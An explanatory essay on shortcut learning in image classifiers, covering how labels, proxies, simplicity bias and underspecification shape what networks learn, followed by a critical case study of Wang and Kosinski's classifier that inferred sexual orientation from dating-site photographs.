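# Do image classifiers learn the concepts their labels name, or visual proxies for them?

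## What a labelled image teaches a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, or a score for each of several categories. Biologists use classifiers to sort photographs from automatic cameras in the wild, radiologists use them to screen X-rays, and a few researchers have built ones meant to read sexual orientation or criminality from a face. Developers rarely write a classifier's rules by hand. They collect pictures, label each with a name, and run a procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces the names. The procedure can use any property of a picture that predicts the name, and in ordinary photographs grass predicts "cow" nearly as well as the cow does. A classifier can therefore name new pictures correctly without having learned what the names mean.

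### Pictures in, scores out

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of lecture notes (Hanada, 2026), gives the example of a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers (red, green and blue), which makes 30,000 in all, so telling cats from dogs means finding a good map from 30,000 numbers to either 0 or 1. The map is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights.

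LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the training loop in *Deep learning*. The network receives a picture and produces one score per category. Before training, the right category is unlikely to get the highest score. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the label, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times with more pictures.

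For the most common loss, the network turns its scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the label is "cow", the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability for "cow", which is about 0.36 at a probability of 0.7 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the slope of this loss with respect to a category's score is the category's probability minus its label, where the label is 1 for the right category and 0 for the rest. At a probability of 0.7, the slope for the cow score is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so training pushes that score up with a strength of 0.3.

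In the last layer, a score is a weighted sum of the activities of internal units, *s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …, so the slope of the loss with respect to any single weight *wᵢ* is (*p* − *y*)·*aᵢ*, where *p* is the probability, *y* the label and *aᵢ* the unit's activity. If one unit is active when a picture contains horns, another is active when it contains green texture, and both have activity 1 on this picture, then the slope is the same for both weights.

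The label is therefore the only statement of the concept that the network receives. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a model trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds, which receives images and labels but no information about what defines either group. A parent teaching a child the word "cow" usually points at the animal, whereas a label applies to the whole picture, including the sky and fence. The only other guidance comes from contrast between images with different labels. If the collection also includes many empty meadows and grazing horses under other labels, grass becomes a much weaker predictor of "cow". If it doesn't, the training loss doesn't favour horns over grass.

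### Concept, cue and proxy

Discussing the later evidence requires five terms, which the cow on its pasture can illustrate. The *label* is the word attached to the picture. The *target concept* is what the people who chose the word meant by it, presumably the animal, wherever it stands. A *cue* is any property of the picture that a classifier could use, such as the shape of an ear, the pattern of the coat, the green in the lower half, the height of the camera, or even the way the software compressed the file. The ears and coat belong to the target concept, but the grass is a *proxy*, a cue that goes with the concept in the training pictures without being part of it. A *shortcut* is a decision rule built on a proxy, so it works on the training data and fails where the correlation no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the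 word this sense, and one of its first examples is a network that classifies cows well on grass but fails when they appear elsewhere.

Whether a feature counts as a proxy depends on what people want the classifier to learn, so nobody can tell from the images alone. Steinmann and colleagues note that if someone wanted to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the spurious cue. They also distinguish two sources of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world (cows mostly stand on grass), so a larger and more representative sample will contain them too. Others come from how the pictures were gathered, for instance when one photographer, who signs every print, supplied all the waterbird pictures.

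A network can encode a cue without relying on it. *Encoding* means that the network's internal activity contains information about the cue, and *reliance* means that the output depends on it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) say that a model relies on a concept if changing the concept would change its answer. In their example, a program that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without basing its score on it. With the cow, an experimenter can show encoding by reading "grass" from the internal activity, often with just a linear probe, a small classifier trained on that activity. To show reliance, the experimenter has to swap the grass for sand and see whether the cow score changes.

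Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, ran this kind of check on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures carried a small, previously unnoticed tag naming the photograph's source. They compared two classifiers with excellent test accuracy, a deep neural network and an older design based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell markedly, while the network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The network also relied on a shortcut, because its score for "aeroplane" depended partly on the plain blue padding that the software added at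 the edges to make pictures square.

### What a score on held-out pictures can show

Test accuracy did not reveal any of this because of how developers usually test classifiers. They split one collection at random, train the classifier on one part and score it on the other, held-out part. Hanada insists on this separation because a program that had merely memorised the training pictures would fail on the held-out ones. But a random split also copies the collection's correlations into both parts, so if cows stand on grass in the training pictures, they do in the test pictures too.

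Many of the studies on faces report their results as an AUC, or "area under the curve". Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, interpret it as the chance that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three pictures of cows get scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and two pictures without cows get 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a picture of a cow with one without, and the cow picture scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the ranking matters, so dividing all the scores by 100 would not change the AUC.

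An AUC of 0.83 is a poor guide to how far to trust a single positive answer, because that also depends on how common the category is. Nor does it mean that 83% of the answers are right. A cut-off might catch 80% of a category's members and wrongly admit 20% of everyone else. If half the pictures in a test set show members, 80% of the pictures that pass do too. In a population where members make up 5%, the AUC is the same, but only about 17% of the pictures that pass show members.

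A classifier's AUC does not show whether it has learned a concept or a proxy for it. In a hypothetical collection, 95% of the cow pictures and 10% of the other pictures show grass. A rule that outputs 1 for grass and 0 otherwise has an AUC of 0.925 on held-out pictures, counting ties as half, even though it uses no information about animals. On a coast where 10% of pictures with cows and 10% of those without show grass, the same rule's AUC falls to 0.5.

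Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to distinguish stars from moons, always placing the stars at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and location. All three also work on new pictures made in the same way, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When the stars and moons appeared in other places, the network did no better than chance, so it had learned location. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in working systems for vision, medicine and language. Networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, performed equally well on held-out data but behaved differently under other conditions.

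A test on pictures from a different source does better. For medical models, Van Calster and colleagues call this external validation, meaning a test on patients from another place, period or setting. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) add, in *Model validation in machine learning*, that data pooled from several hospitals can support a claim about a new hospital only if whole hospitals stay out of the training set. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on animal photographs from ten motion-triggered cameras in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19% on pictures that the same cameras took on other days, and 41% on pictures from nine new locations in the same region with a similar mix of species.

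The obvious reading is that the network had learned the backgrounds, and that is probably part of it. But Beery and colleagues also trained on pictures cropped to the animal, and the error still more than doubled, from 8% to 20%. Lighting, camera model and distance also vary from site to site. So a drop on new data shows that something in the rule was tied to the old source, without showing which cue it was. (Researchers still use these pictures for the purpose: *WildIng* (2026), a model built to cope with changes of region, is among those tested on them.)

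### Features, things and traits

How far a proxy can stand in for a concept, and how to detect this, depends on the kind of concept. Some concepts, such as having stripes or wearing glasses, consist of visible features. A classifier can still learn a proxy for these, such as age for glasses, because the two are correlated in many image collections. But anyone can check the label by looking at the image, and an editor can add or remove the feature itself.

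Cows and boats are visible, so here too a person can check the label against the picture. But each usually appears in a particular setting, and a classifier may learn the setting instead of the object. A tester can separate the two by finding or making pictures of cows without grass and grass without cows.

Sexual orientation, criminality and personality are not directly visible in a photograph. Their labels come from outside the picture, from a dating profile, a court record or a questionnaire. Every cue the classifier can use is therefore at best a correlate of the trait, such as grooming, expression, camera angle or perhaps the shape of a jaw. These cues are all proxies under the definition above, so the classifier cannot be using the concept itself. The useful questions are what produced the correlation and what the label measured in the first place.

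A classifier's high accuracy on a label does not show that the trait it names is visible in a photograph. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 2,832 categories of people in ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million labelled pictures behind much of modern computer vision. They excluded 1,593 as potentially offensive and had crowd workers rate how easily each of the other 1,239 brings an image to mind. Only 158 scored 4 or more out of 5. ImageNet still had pictures for the rest, because search engines return the most distinctive pictures for any word. For example, you can't reliably tell from a photograph that someone is Bahamian, but a search for the word returns people in traditional Bahamian costume.

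Yang and colleagues then trained a network on 143 of the categories. It correctly classified 89% of the images labelled "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, although the category had an imageability rating of only 2.5. The images mostly showed ancient artefacts, and some had no person in them. Chance accuracy would be under 1%, but the network averaged 53% on the low-rated categories, not very far below its 64% on the high-rated ones.

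The groups overlap. "Mother" is easy to picture, like "cow", but hard to verify, like a personality trait. It had a high rating, 4.3, and its pictures mostly show women holding children. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for fairness in computer vision, makes the same distinction between imagining a mother and determining from a photograph whether someone is one.

### Three tests for tracking a concept

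The standard comparison for right answers reached on the wrong basis is Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions before German audiences in the early 1900s by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people concluded that there was no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He was responding to a slight, involuntary change in the questioner's posture and expression as the taps reached the right number. More shows with the same owner would only have produced more correct answers. Pfungst found the cue by separating the questions from the sight of a questioner who knew the answers, since the two had always gone together.

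The same approach yields three tests for a classifier. First, the score for a concept should stay high when other things in the image change, such as when a cow is shown on a beach, at night, or in a corner of the frame. Second, the score should drop when the concept is removed, such as when the cow is painted out of the meadow or replaced with a horse. Third, the score should be high for unusual instances too, such as a calf, a shaggy Highland cow, or a cow lying down with its back to the camera.

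Either test alone is easy to pass without learning the concept. A program that answers "cow" to every picture passes the test of changing the background. A grass detector passes the test of changing the concept if the tester replaces a cow in a meadow with a boat at sea, so the rest of the picture must stay the same. A detector of black and white patches could pass both tests on Friesian cattle but miss brown cows. D'Amour and colleagues call the corresponding experiments contrastive evaluations, which modify one picture and compare the outputs, and shifted evaluations, which score the classifier on a deliberately different collection of pictures. They also describe stratified evaluations, which split an ordinary test set by some feature, such as whether the cow is on grass, and compare the scores.

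A classifier can also fail partially: if its cow score drops from 0.99 to 0.8 on a beach, it relies on both the animal and the background. Context affects people too. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people react faster to objects in their expected context, though missing context harms their answers much less. Beery and colleagues show a worse classifier failure, in which a commercial service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for an animal on an Alpine pasture but left the word out of its top five labels for cows on a beach. Passing is also limited evidence, because "everything other than the concept" is an open list and an experimenter can only vary what comes to mind. People who manually inspected the images for such cues missed the blue padding around the aeroplanes.

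These tests are harder when the trait is not visible. An editor can remove the cow from a picture of a meadow, but nobody can edit a photograph of a man to change only his sexual orientation, because no pixels correspond to it. Researchers instead remove or equalise the cues that might carry the correlation, one after another, and see how much of the AUC is left.

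## Why labels alone do not decide which cue is learned

The label "cow" does not specify whether a classifier should use the animal or the grass around it. Even when the animal is clearly visible, whether training settles on it depends partly on which rule predicts the labels best and partly on which rules networks tend to learn first.

### The best rule for the label

Suppose a classifier can read two cues from each picture, the animal's shape and the background, and each cue indicates either "cow" or "not cow". Half the pictures show cows. The shape agrees with the label in 90% of the training pictures, and the background agrees in 95%. Given the label, the cues err independently, so the background is wrong no more often when the shape is wrong than when it is right.

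Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, treat the same problem as a vote among experts of unequal skill. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that the best rule weights each expert by the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that the expert is right. Applied to cues, the rule adds the weights of those that point to "cow", subtracts the weights of those that don't, and answers "cow" if the total is positive.

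The proof compares the probability of the cue readings under each label. If the picture shows a cow, that probability is a product, with a factor *p* for each cue that points to "cow" and 1 − *p* for each cue that points away. If the picture doesn't show a cow, the factors swap. Picking the label with the larger product minimises errors, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two products equals the weighted sum.

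Here shape has a weight of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and background has a weight of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Because the background's weight is larger, the best rule gives the background's answer even when shape disagrees. This rule is right 95% of the time in training, 50% if backgrounds become random, and 5% if they are reversed so that only 5% match the label. A rule that used shape alone would be right 90% of the time in all three cases, but it would score lower on any test set drawn from the training collection.

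Shape still affects the probabilities. When the two cues agree, their weights add up to 5.14, giving the class they indicate a probability of 0.994. When they disagree, the class indicated by the background gets a probability of only 0.68. The average loss is 0.325 with shape alone, 0.199 with background alone and 0.119 with both, so training pushes towards using both the concept (shape) and the proxy (background).

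If a second shape cue, such as the outline of the head, is also right 90% of the time and errs independently, the two shape cues have a combined weight of 4.39, which is more than the background's. The best rule therefore follows the shape cues when they agree and the background when they disagree.

| Rule | Backgrounds as in training | Random backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
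| One shape cue alone | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Best rule, one shape cue and background | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Best rule, two shape cues and background | 98.1% | 90% | 81.9% |

The shape cues disagree in 18% of pictures. The background helps in training on these pictures, and they are also where reversing it causes errors. Training can therefore favor keeping the background as a proxy, even in a rule that mostly tracks the animal.

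Berend and Kontorovich make two assumptions and call independence the only truly restrictive one. Photographs often violate it. If a fence hides the head and the body in the same pictures, the two shape cues fail together. If they always fail together, they count as one cue, and the background again determines the outcome.

### Different rules with the same score

In the example with one shape cue, any procedure that predicts the training labels as well as possible has to use the background. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the photograph doesn't show, so even a classifier that interpreted the lesion perfectly could predict better by using the ink.

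Some failures are not structural, because two networks with the same training can have different defects. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance choices. Their accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions, two copies of the network gave different answers for 51% of the photographs on average, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures from the same categories.

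D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease, whose AUCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training set than on the standard test set. They call the general problem underspecification, meaning that several rules fit the training data and score about equally well on held-out data, so chance determines which one a classifier learns.

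But chance only partly explains which cues networks learn. Pixelating the pictures lowered the 50 networks' scores by 56 points on average, while changing the random seed moved the result by only a few points. Some loss was inevitable because pixelation destroys information. But the networks may also have shared a tendency to use certain cues, and experiments with simpler data show that such tendencies exist.

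### Simple cues come first

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a small colour photograph in the bottom half. One category paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a truck. They trained four standard networks on 50,000 of these pictures, then shuffled one half at a time among the test pictures. Shuffling the digits scrambled the networks' scores, while shuffling the vehicles had essentially no effect, so the networks were not using the vehicles. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

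This tendency to learn simple rules is called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues measure a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the categories using that cue alone. In the experiment with digits, ignoring the harder cue did not reduce training accuracy because the digits always predicted the label. In another experiment, ignoring the harder cues did reduce accuracy. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one number predicted the label 95% of the time. Each of the other numbers predicted it perfectly, but only through a pattern of seven alternating bands. Small networks used only the simple number and reached about 95% on test data. Without that number, the same networks reached 100%. A purely statistical account can't explain this, since the best rule would have ignored the simple number.

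It is less clear how far this carries over to photographs, where there is no simple way to count the straight pieces that "grass" and "cow" need. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature.

One cause of the bias is that the slope of the loss shrinks as the right category's probability nears 1. Once the grass alone has brought the probability for "cow" to 0.99, the slope for the cow score is only 0.01 in size, so a cow picture hardly changes the weights that respond to horns. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation, after the gradient, which is all these slopes together. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues proved a version for two cues in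 very wide networks, whose output is nearly linear in their weights. They showed that if training couples the two cues, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

Pictures of cows on sand still cause large changes to the network's weights, because a network that relies on grass misclassifies them. But there are few such pictures, and according to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the network then overfits to them. It can memorise the individual pictures without learning what a cow looks like.

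Pezeshki and colleagues tested their account on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour, where the task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in another, but only 10% of the time in the test set. Standard training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%. Adding a penalty on large output scores, which keeps the training signal from fading, raised it to 68.4%. The penalised network still used colour: on blank coloured images, both networks were right 9.4% of the time. But it had also learned the shapes of the digits, which usually outweighed colour when a digit was present.

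However, the experiment doesn't isolate gradient starvation. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could agree with the label at most 75% of the time, while colour agreed about 85% of the time. A classifier using the log-odds rule would also have followed colour. The penalised network had lower training accuracy than the unpenalised network, 70.0% against 91.1%. The researchers also tuned the penalty using the test set.

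Their experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, is more informative because the label names something visible. A standard network classifying hair as blond or dark averaged 94.6% accuracy but only 40.4% for blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training pictures. A variant of the penalty raised this worst-group accuracy to 83.2% but lowered the average to 91.6%.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a case where the true rule always predicts the label and the proxy is less accurate. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, and neither is informative without the other. A third input, the proxy, matches the label in all but a small share of examples. They proved that in a two-layer network under ordinary training, the proxy's influence grows exponentially fast at first. The proxy then fits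 most examples so well that it suppresses learning of the true rule. If the exceptions become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the true rule without the proxy present.

In simulations where the share of exceptions stayed fixed and was large enough, the network later learned the true rule and classified both groups correctly, although a separate set of units still carried the proxy. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised network with a single unit. Its output first settles at the proxy's log-odds, which is 2.20 with 10% exceptions. The true cue then grows at a rate of 2*λ*(1 − *λ*) times that value, where *λ* is the share of exceptions. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% slows this growth by a factor of about 4.3.

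### Predictive cues and available cues

Simplicity is only one property that can make a network use a cue more than its log-odds justify. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input).

In their main experiments, each example was a list of 100 numbers that mixed two cues. They made one cue more available by multiplying it by a larger factor, and counted a network as biased only to the extent that it relied on that cue more than the statistically optimal rule would. When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the other cue. The bias was larger in deeper networks and relatively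 small in linear ones.

In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colours carried the cues, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) also relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may partly explain why networks use them so much. Networks also relied too heavily on backgrounds in bird pictures, and on smiles when the label was "attractive".

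Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate condition for which of two cues a two-layer network with a common kind of nonlinear unit is more sensitive to. It is the cue with the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the cue's amplification and *μ* measures how far apart the cue places the two categories. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04, so amplifying the less reliable cue by a factor of about 1.24 is enough to make the network more sensitive to it. The condition gives the direction of the bias but not its size, because the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative.

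Linear networks can themselves be biased towards larger groups of similar pictures. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) models a training set as clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. A linear network learns the larger cluster faster, and that cluster keeps more influence after training. In the simplest version of the model, the centre of a cluster gets a score of *π*/(*π* + *v*), where the target is 1, *π* is the cluster's share of the pictures and *v* is the average variance within clusters. With *v* = 0.1, cows on grass (47.5% of the pictures) score 0.83 and cows on sand (2.5%) score 0.20. With *v* = 0.001, they score 1.00 and 0.96. So an imbalance does much more harm when the pictures within each cluster vary a lot, as photographs do. Lim and colleagues show that the preference for larger clusters can survive the kind of penalty that Pezeshki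 and colleagues proposed, so gradient starvation cannot be its only cause.

### When varied data make the concept the cheaper rule

A serious objection is that, with enough variety in the backgrounds and in the other labels, no simple background rule fits the training set, and shape may be the simplest rule that does. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the hope behind this objection as growing the training set until it covers every combination of features.

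*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the preferred rule is the one that takes the fewest bits. The count includes the bits needed to describe the rule and the bits needed to correct its predictions on all *N* training pictures. The description stays the same length while the corrections grow with *N*, so with enough data, a complex but accurate rule takes fewer bits in total than a simpler, less accurate one.

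Suppose a background rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while a shape rule takes 50,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. Correcting errors takes another 0.286 bits per picture for the background rule and 0.081 for the shape rule, so the shape rule gives a shorter total description after about 238,000 pictures. If more varied backgrounds reduce the background rule's accuracy to 80%, this happens after about 76,000 pictures. Marty and colleagues compared their theory with neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST and report that the networks switched cues in the order it predicts.

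The reply therefore succeeds only if the concept predicts the label better than the proxy does. This is plausible for cows. D'Amour and colleagues note that in many perception problems the relevant features are enough to identify the label with high certainty. A shape cue that is right 99.9% of the time has a weight of 6.9, which is more than the combined weight of two independent background cues that are each right 95% of the time. In the example with a single 90% shape cue, however, more data of the same kind would never help, because the best rule follows the background.

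The exceptions also have to be common enough for the network to learn from them and not just memorise them, and the added variety must not introduce a new proxy. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), a study of programs that control robots from what they observe, traces shortcuts to low diversity within each part of a pooled dataset and large gaps between the parts. If one archive supplies the cows and another the horses, pooling them makes the archive's style a cue. Marty and colleagues predict a related problem when *N* is very large. Past a second threshold, the network benefits from learning complicated signs of where a picture came from and combining them with the concept. The resulting rule is the most accurate on the training sources but can fail on a new source.

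Having many labels helps only partly, because a proxy that can't identify every category can still narrow the options. Grass can't separate cows from horses and sheep, so the network needs another cue for that, but grass still separates all three from boats. With four pasture animals and four kinds of boat, all equally common, the background provides one of the three bits needed to identify the category.

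Larger scale seems to help only partly. D'Amour and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and a larger network that had first learned from 300 million images. The larger network correctly classified 52.0% of ObjectNet's photographs, twice ResNet-50's 25.9% but still far below its own 86.2% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Pairs of networks that differed only in their last stage of training disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet photographs. These models date from 2020, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy is now. Balancing the data also has limits. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that simplicity bias can do harm even when the groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, if one group is harder for the network to learn than another.

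### Perfect confounding

The reply fails completely if every training picture of a cow shows grass and no other picture does. D'Amour and colleagues call this a lack of positivity, meaning that some combinations of cues never occur in the data, here cows without grass and grass without cows. The background's log-odds become infinite, and a perfect grass detector and a perfect cow detector have the same loss on every training picture. In the compression account, the shape rule then needs as many corrections as the background rule, so its total description stays longer however many pictures there are. As Fel and colleagues put it, two features that reduce the loss equally well are equally good choices as far as training is concerned.

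Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network can learn chess or learn to read the arrows, and either gives perfect results on the book. They argue that the real problem is that the network fails to learn chess, even though the positions contain the information it needs. A training method that makes the network rely on all the predictive cues might help it learn some chess. But the network would still use the arrows too, and nothing in the book shows which cue to trust when they conflict.

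Only information from outside the confounded labels can settle which cue the network should learn. This could be a few pictures of cows on sand, earlier training on other pictures, or a person's instruction to avoid grass as a cue. Fel and colleagues turn such an instruction into a penalty on the network's internal activity. Perfect confounding is unlikely for cows in a large collection of photographs, but it is a realistic danger in a small one, for example if a single camera took all the pictures with one label and none of the others.

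## Composite faces and the sexual orientation classifier

Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, built a program that distinguished photographs of gay and straight people far better than chance. A photograph doesn't show whom somebody is attracted to, so the program must have used visible traits that correlate with sexual orientation, and researchers have since disputed which ones. Wang and Kosinski emphasised the shape of the face. Their critics pointed to glasses, make-up, beards and the height at which people hold a phone. Both sides cited the same four blurred portraits, which Wang and Kosinski had made by averaging faces.

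### From dating profiles to a score

Wang and Kosinski collected photographs from public profiles on a US dating website and labelled people by the sex of the partners they said they wanted. After discarding pictures in which the face was hidden, too small or turned away, they had 35,326 images of 14,776 white adults, half gay and half straight. The label therefore records what people openly sought on one website. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, note that same-sex identity, desire and behaviour overlap only partly, so another reasonable label might have sorted some of these people differently.

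Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, an existing network trained to recognise the same person in different photographs, to turn each picture into 4,096 numbers. They then compressed these to 500. They used the sexual orientation labels only in the last step, to fit a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum *s* of the 500 numbers into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ).

On held-out photographs, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. (Some news reports gave 0.74 for women, from an earlier version of the paper.) Given photographs of one gay man and one straight man, the classifier therefore gives the gay man the higher score 81% of the time. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Extra photographs help because accidents such as a shadow or a half-closed eye average out. But a man's jaw is in all five pictures, and his glasses usually are too, so the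 gain doesn't show whether the classifier used the jaw or the glasses.

Human judges from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, reached 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a course on bad quantitative arguments, objects that the regression had thousands of labelled examples while the judges had no practice. The task requires weighing cues as well as noticing them, and a judge may see that a man has a baseball cap and no beard without knowing how much either fact should change the odds. Similarly, a program that had learned blackjack from a camera feed would beat untrained players, but this would not show that it could see through the cards.

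This objection weakens the claim about perception but leaves the AUC of 0.81 untouched.

### Masks, outlines and femininity

To find which parts of a picture affected the classifier's score, Wang and Kosinski covered one small patch at a time and recorded how much the score changed. Covering the background made almost no difference. The score was most sensitive around the nose, eyes, eyebrows, cheeks, hairline and chin for men, and around the nose, corners of the mouth, hair and neckline for women.

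This tests what the classifier relies on, and the result makes it unlikely that it was using backgrounds such as bedrooms or beaches the way a cow classifier uses grass. But the test doesn't separate facial features from grooming or clothing. A patch over the eyes hides their shape along with any eyeshadow or glasses, a patch over the chin hides both jaw and beard, and a patch over the neckline hides clothing.

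Wang and Kosinski then trained new classifiers using only the positions of landmarks that a program had marked along the outline of the face and around the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. The outline alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and above 0.60 for women. This is the paper's strongest evidence that face shape plays a role, because these classifiers had no access to skin tone or eyeshadow. But the positions of landmarks in a flat photograph depend on the height of the camera and the person's expression as well as on bone. A beard can also change where a program places the edge of the jaw. Calling Bullshit argues that only three-dimensional measurements of the head could reliably separate anatomy from self-presentation.

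Wang and Kosinski also tested whether gay people's faces were atypical for their gender. They trained a separate classifier to tell men from women and used its output as a measure of femininity. Femininity correlated with the score for being gay at 0.20 among men and −0.21 among women. Squaring these correlations shows that femininity accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the scores. Used alone to predict orientation, it gave an AUC of 0.57 for men and 0.58 for women. So gender atypicality, at least as this classifier measured it, explains little of the orientation classifier's AUC of 0.81. The measure is also not purely anatomical, because a classifier that separates men from women in ordinary photographs can use make-up and hair.

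Finally, they tried the classifier on Facebook pictures of about 900 men who said they were interested in men and had liked at least two pages such as "Gay and Fabulous". The AUC was 0.74 for telling these men from straight men on the dating site. The classifier could barely tell the gay men on Facebook from the gay men on the dating site (0.53), which suggests that the dating photographs were not unusually revealing. But the test had no straight men from Facebook, because they couldn't reliably identify any there. As Gelman and colleagues point out, men who publicly like such pages may well be using their pictures to communicate their orientation too.

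### From pairs of faces to a population

Choosing between two faces when exactly one belongs to a gay person is much easier than judging a single face. The Conversation compared the task to airport security where baggage handlers only had to say which of two X-rays contained the gun.

Wang and Kosinski use the same example in their paper and in *Author Note*, a collection of replies to critics that they last updated in 2022. It supposes 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.91, as in the test with five photographs. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay. A random 100 would include seven, so the classifier does far better than chance, but more than half of the men it picks out are straight. Of the top 30, 23 are gay, and nine of the top ten are.

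Labeling the top 100 men gay and everyone else straight gives 53 false positives and misses 23 gay men, so it is correct for 924 of the 1,000. Labeling everyone straight is correct for 930. Kosinski and Wang reply that overall accuracy is a poor measure for a rare category. They are right, because someone who wants a short list of targets cares how many gay men are on it.

Gelman and colleagues consider a less favourable case, in which 4% of people are gay and a test correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. Only 27% of the people it flags as gay would then be gay. Gelman and colleagues add that neither this study nor an earlier one with human judges suggests that more than half of the people flagged in the general population would be gay. That proportion depends on the cut-off, and 23 out of 30 is well over half. But the figure of 23 assumes that the classifier would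 rank the general population as well as it ranked openly gay and straight people on a dating site, which the study didn't test.

### How the composites were made

The four portraits are composite faces. For each sex, Wang and Kosinski took the 100 images that the classifier scored as most likely to show a gay person and the 100 it scored as least likely, using only faces that looked almost straight at the camera. They averaged the positions of the facial landmarks, warped each picture to match the average positions, and then averaged the pictures pixel by pixel. They also drew average outlines, each from 500 faces.

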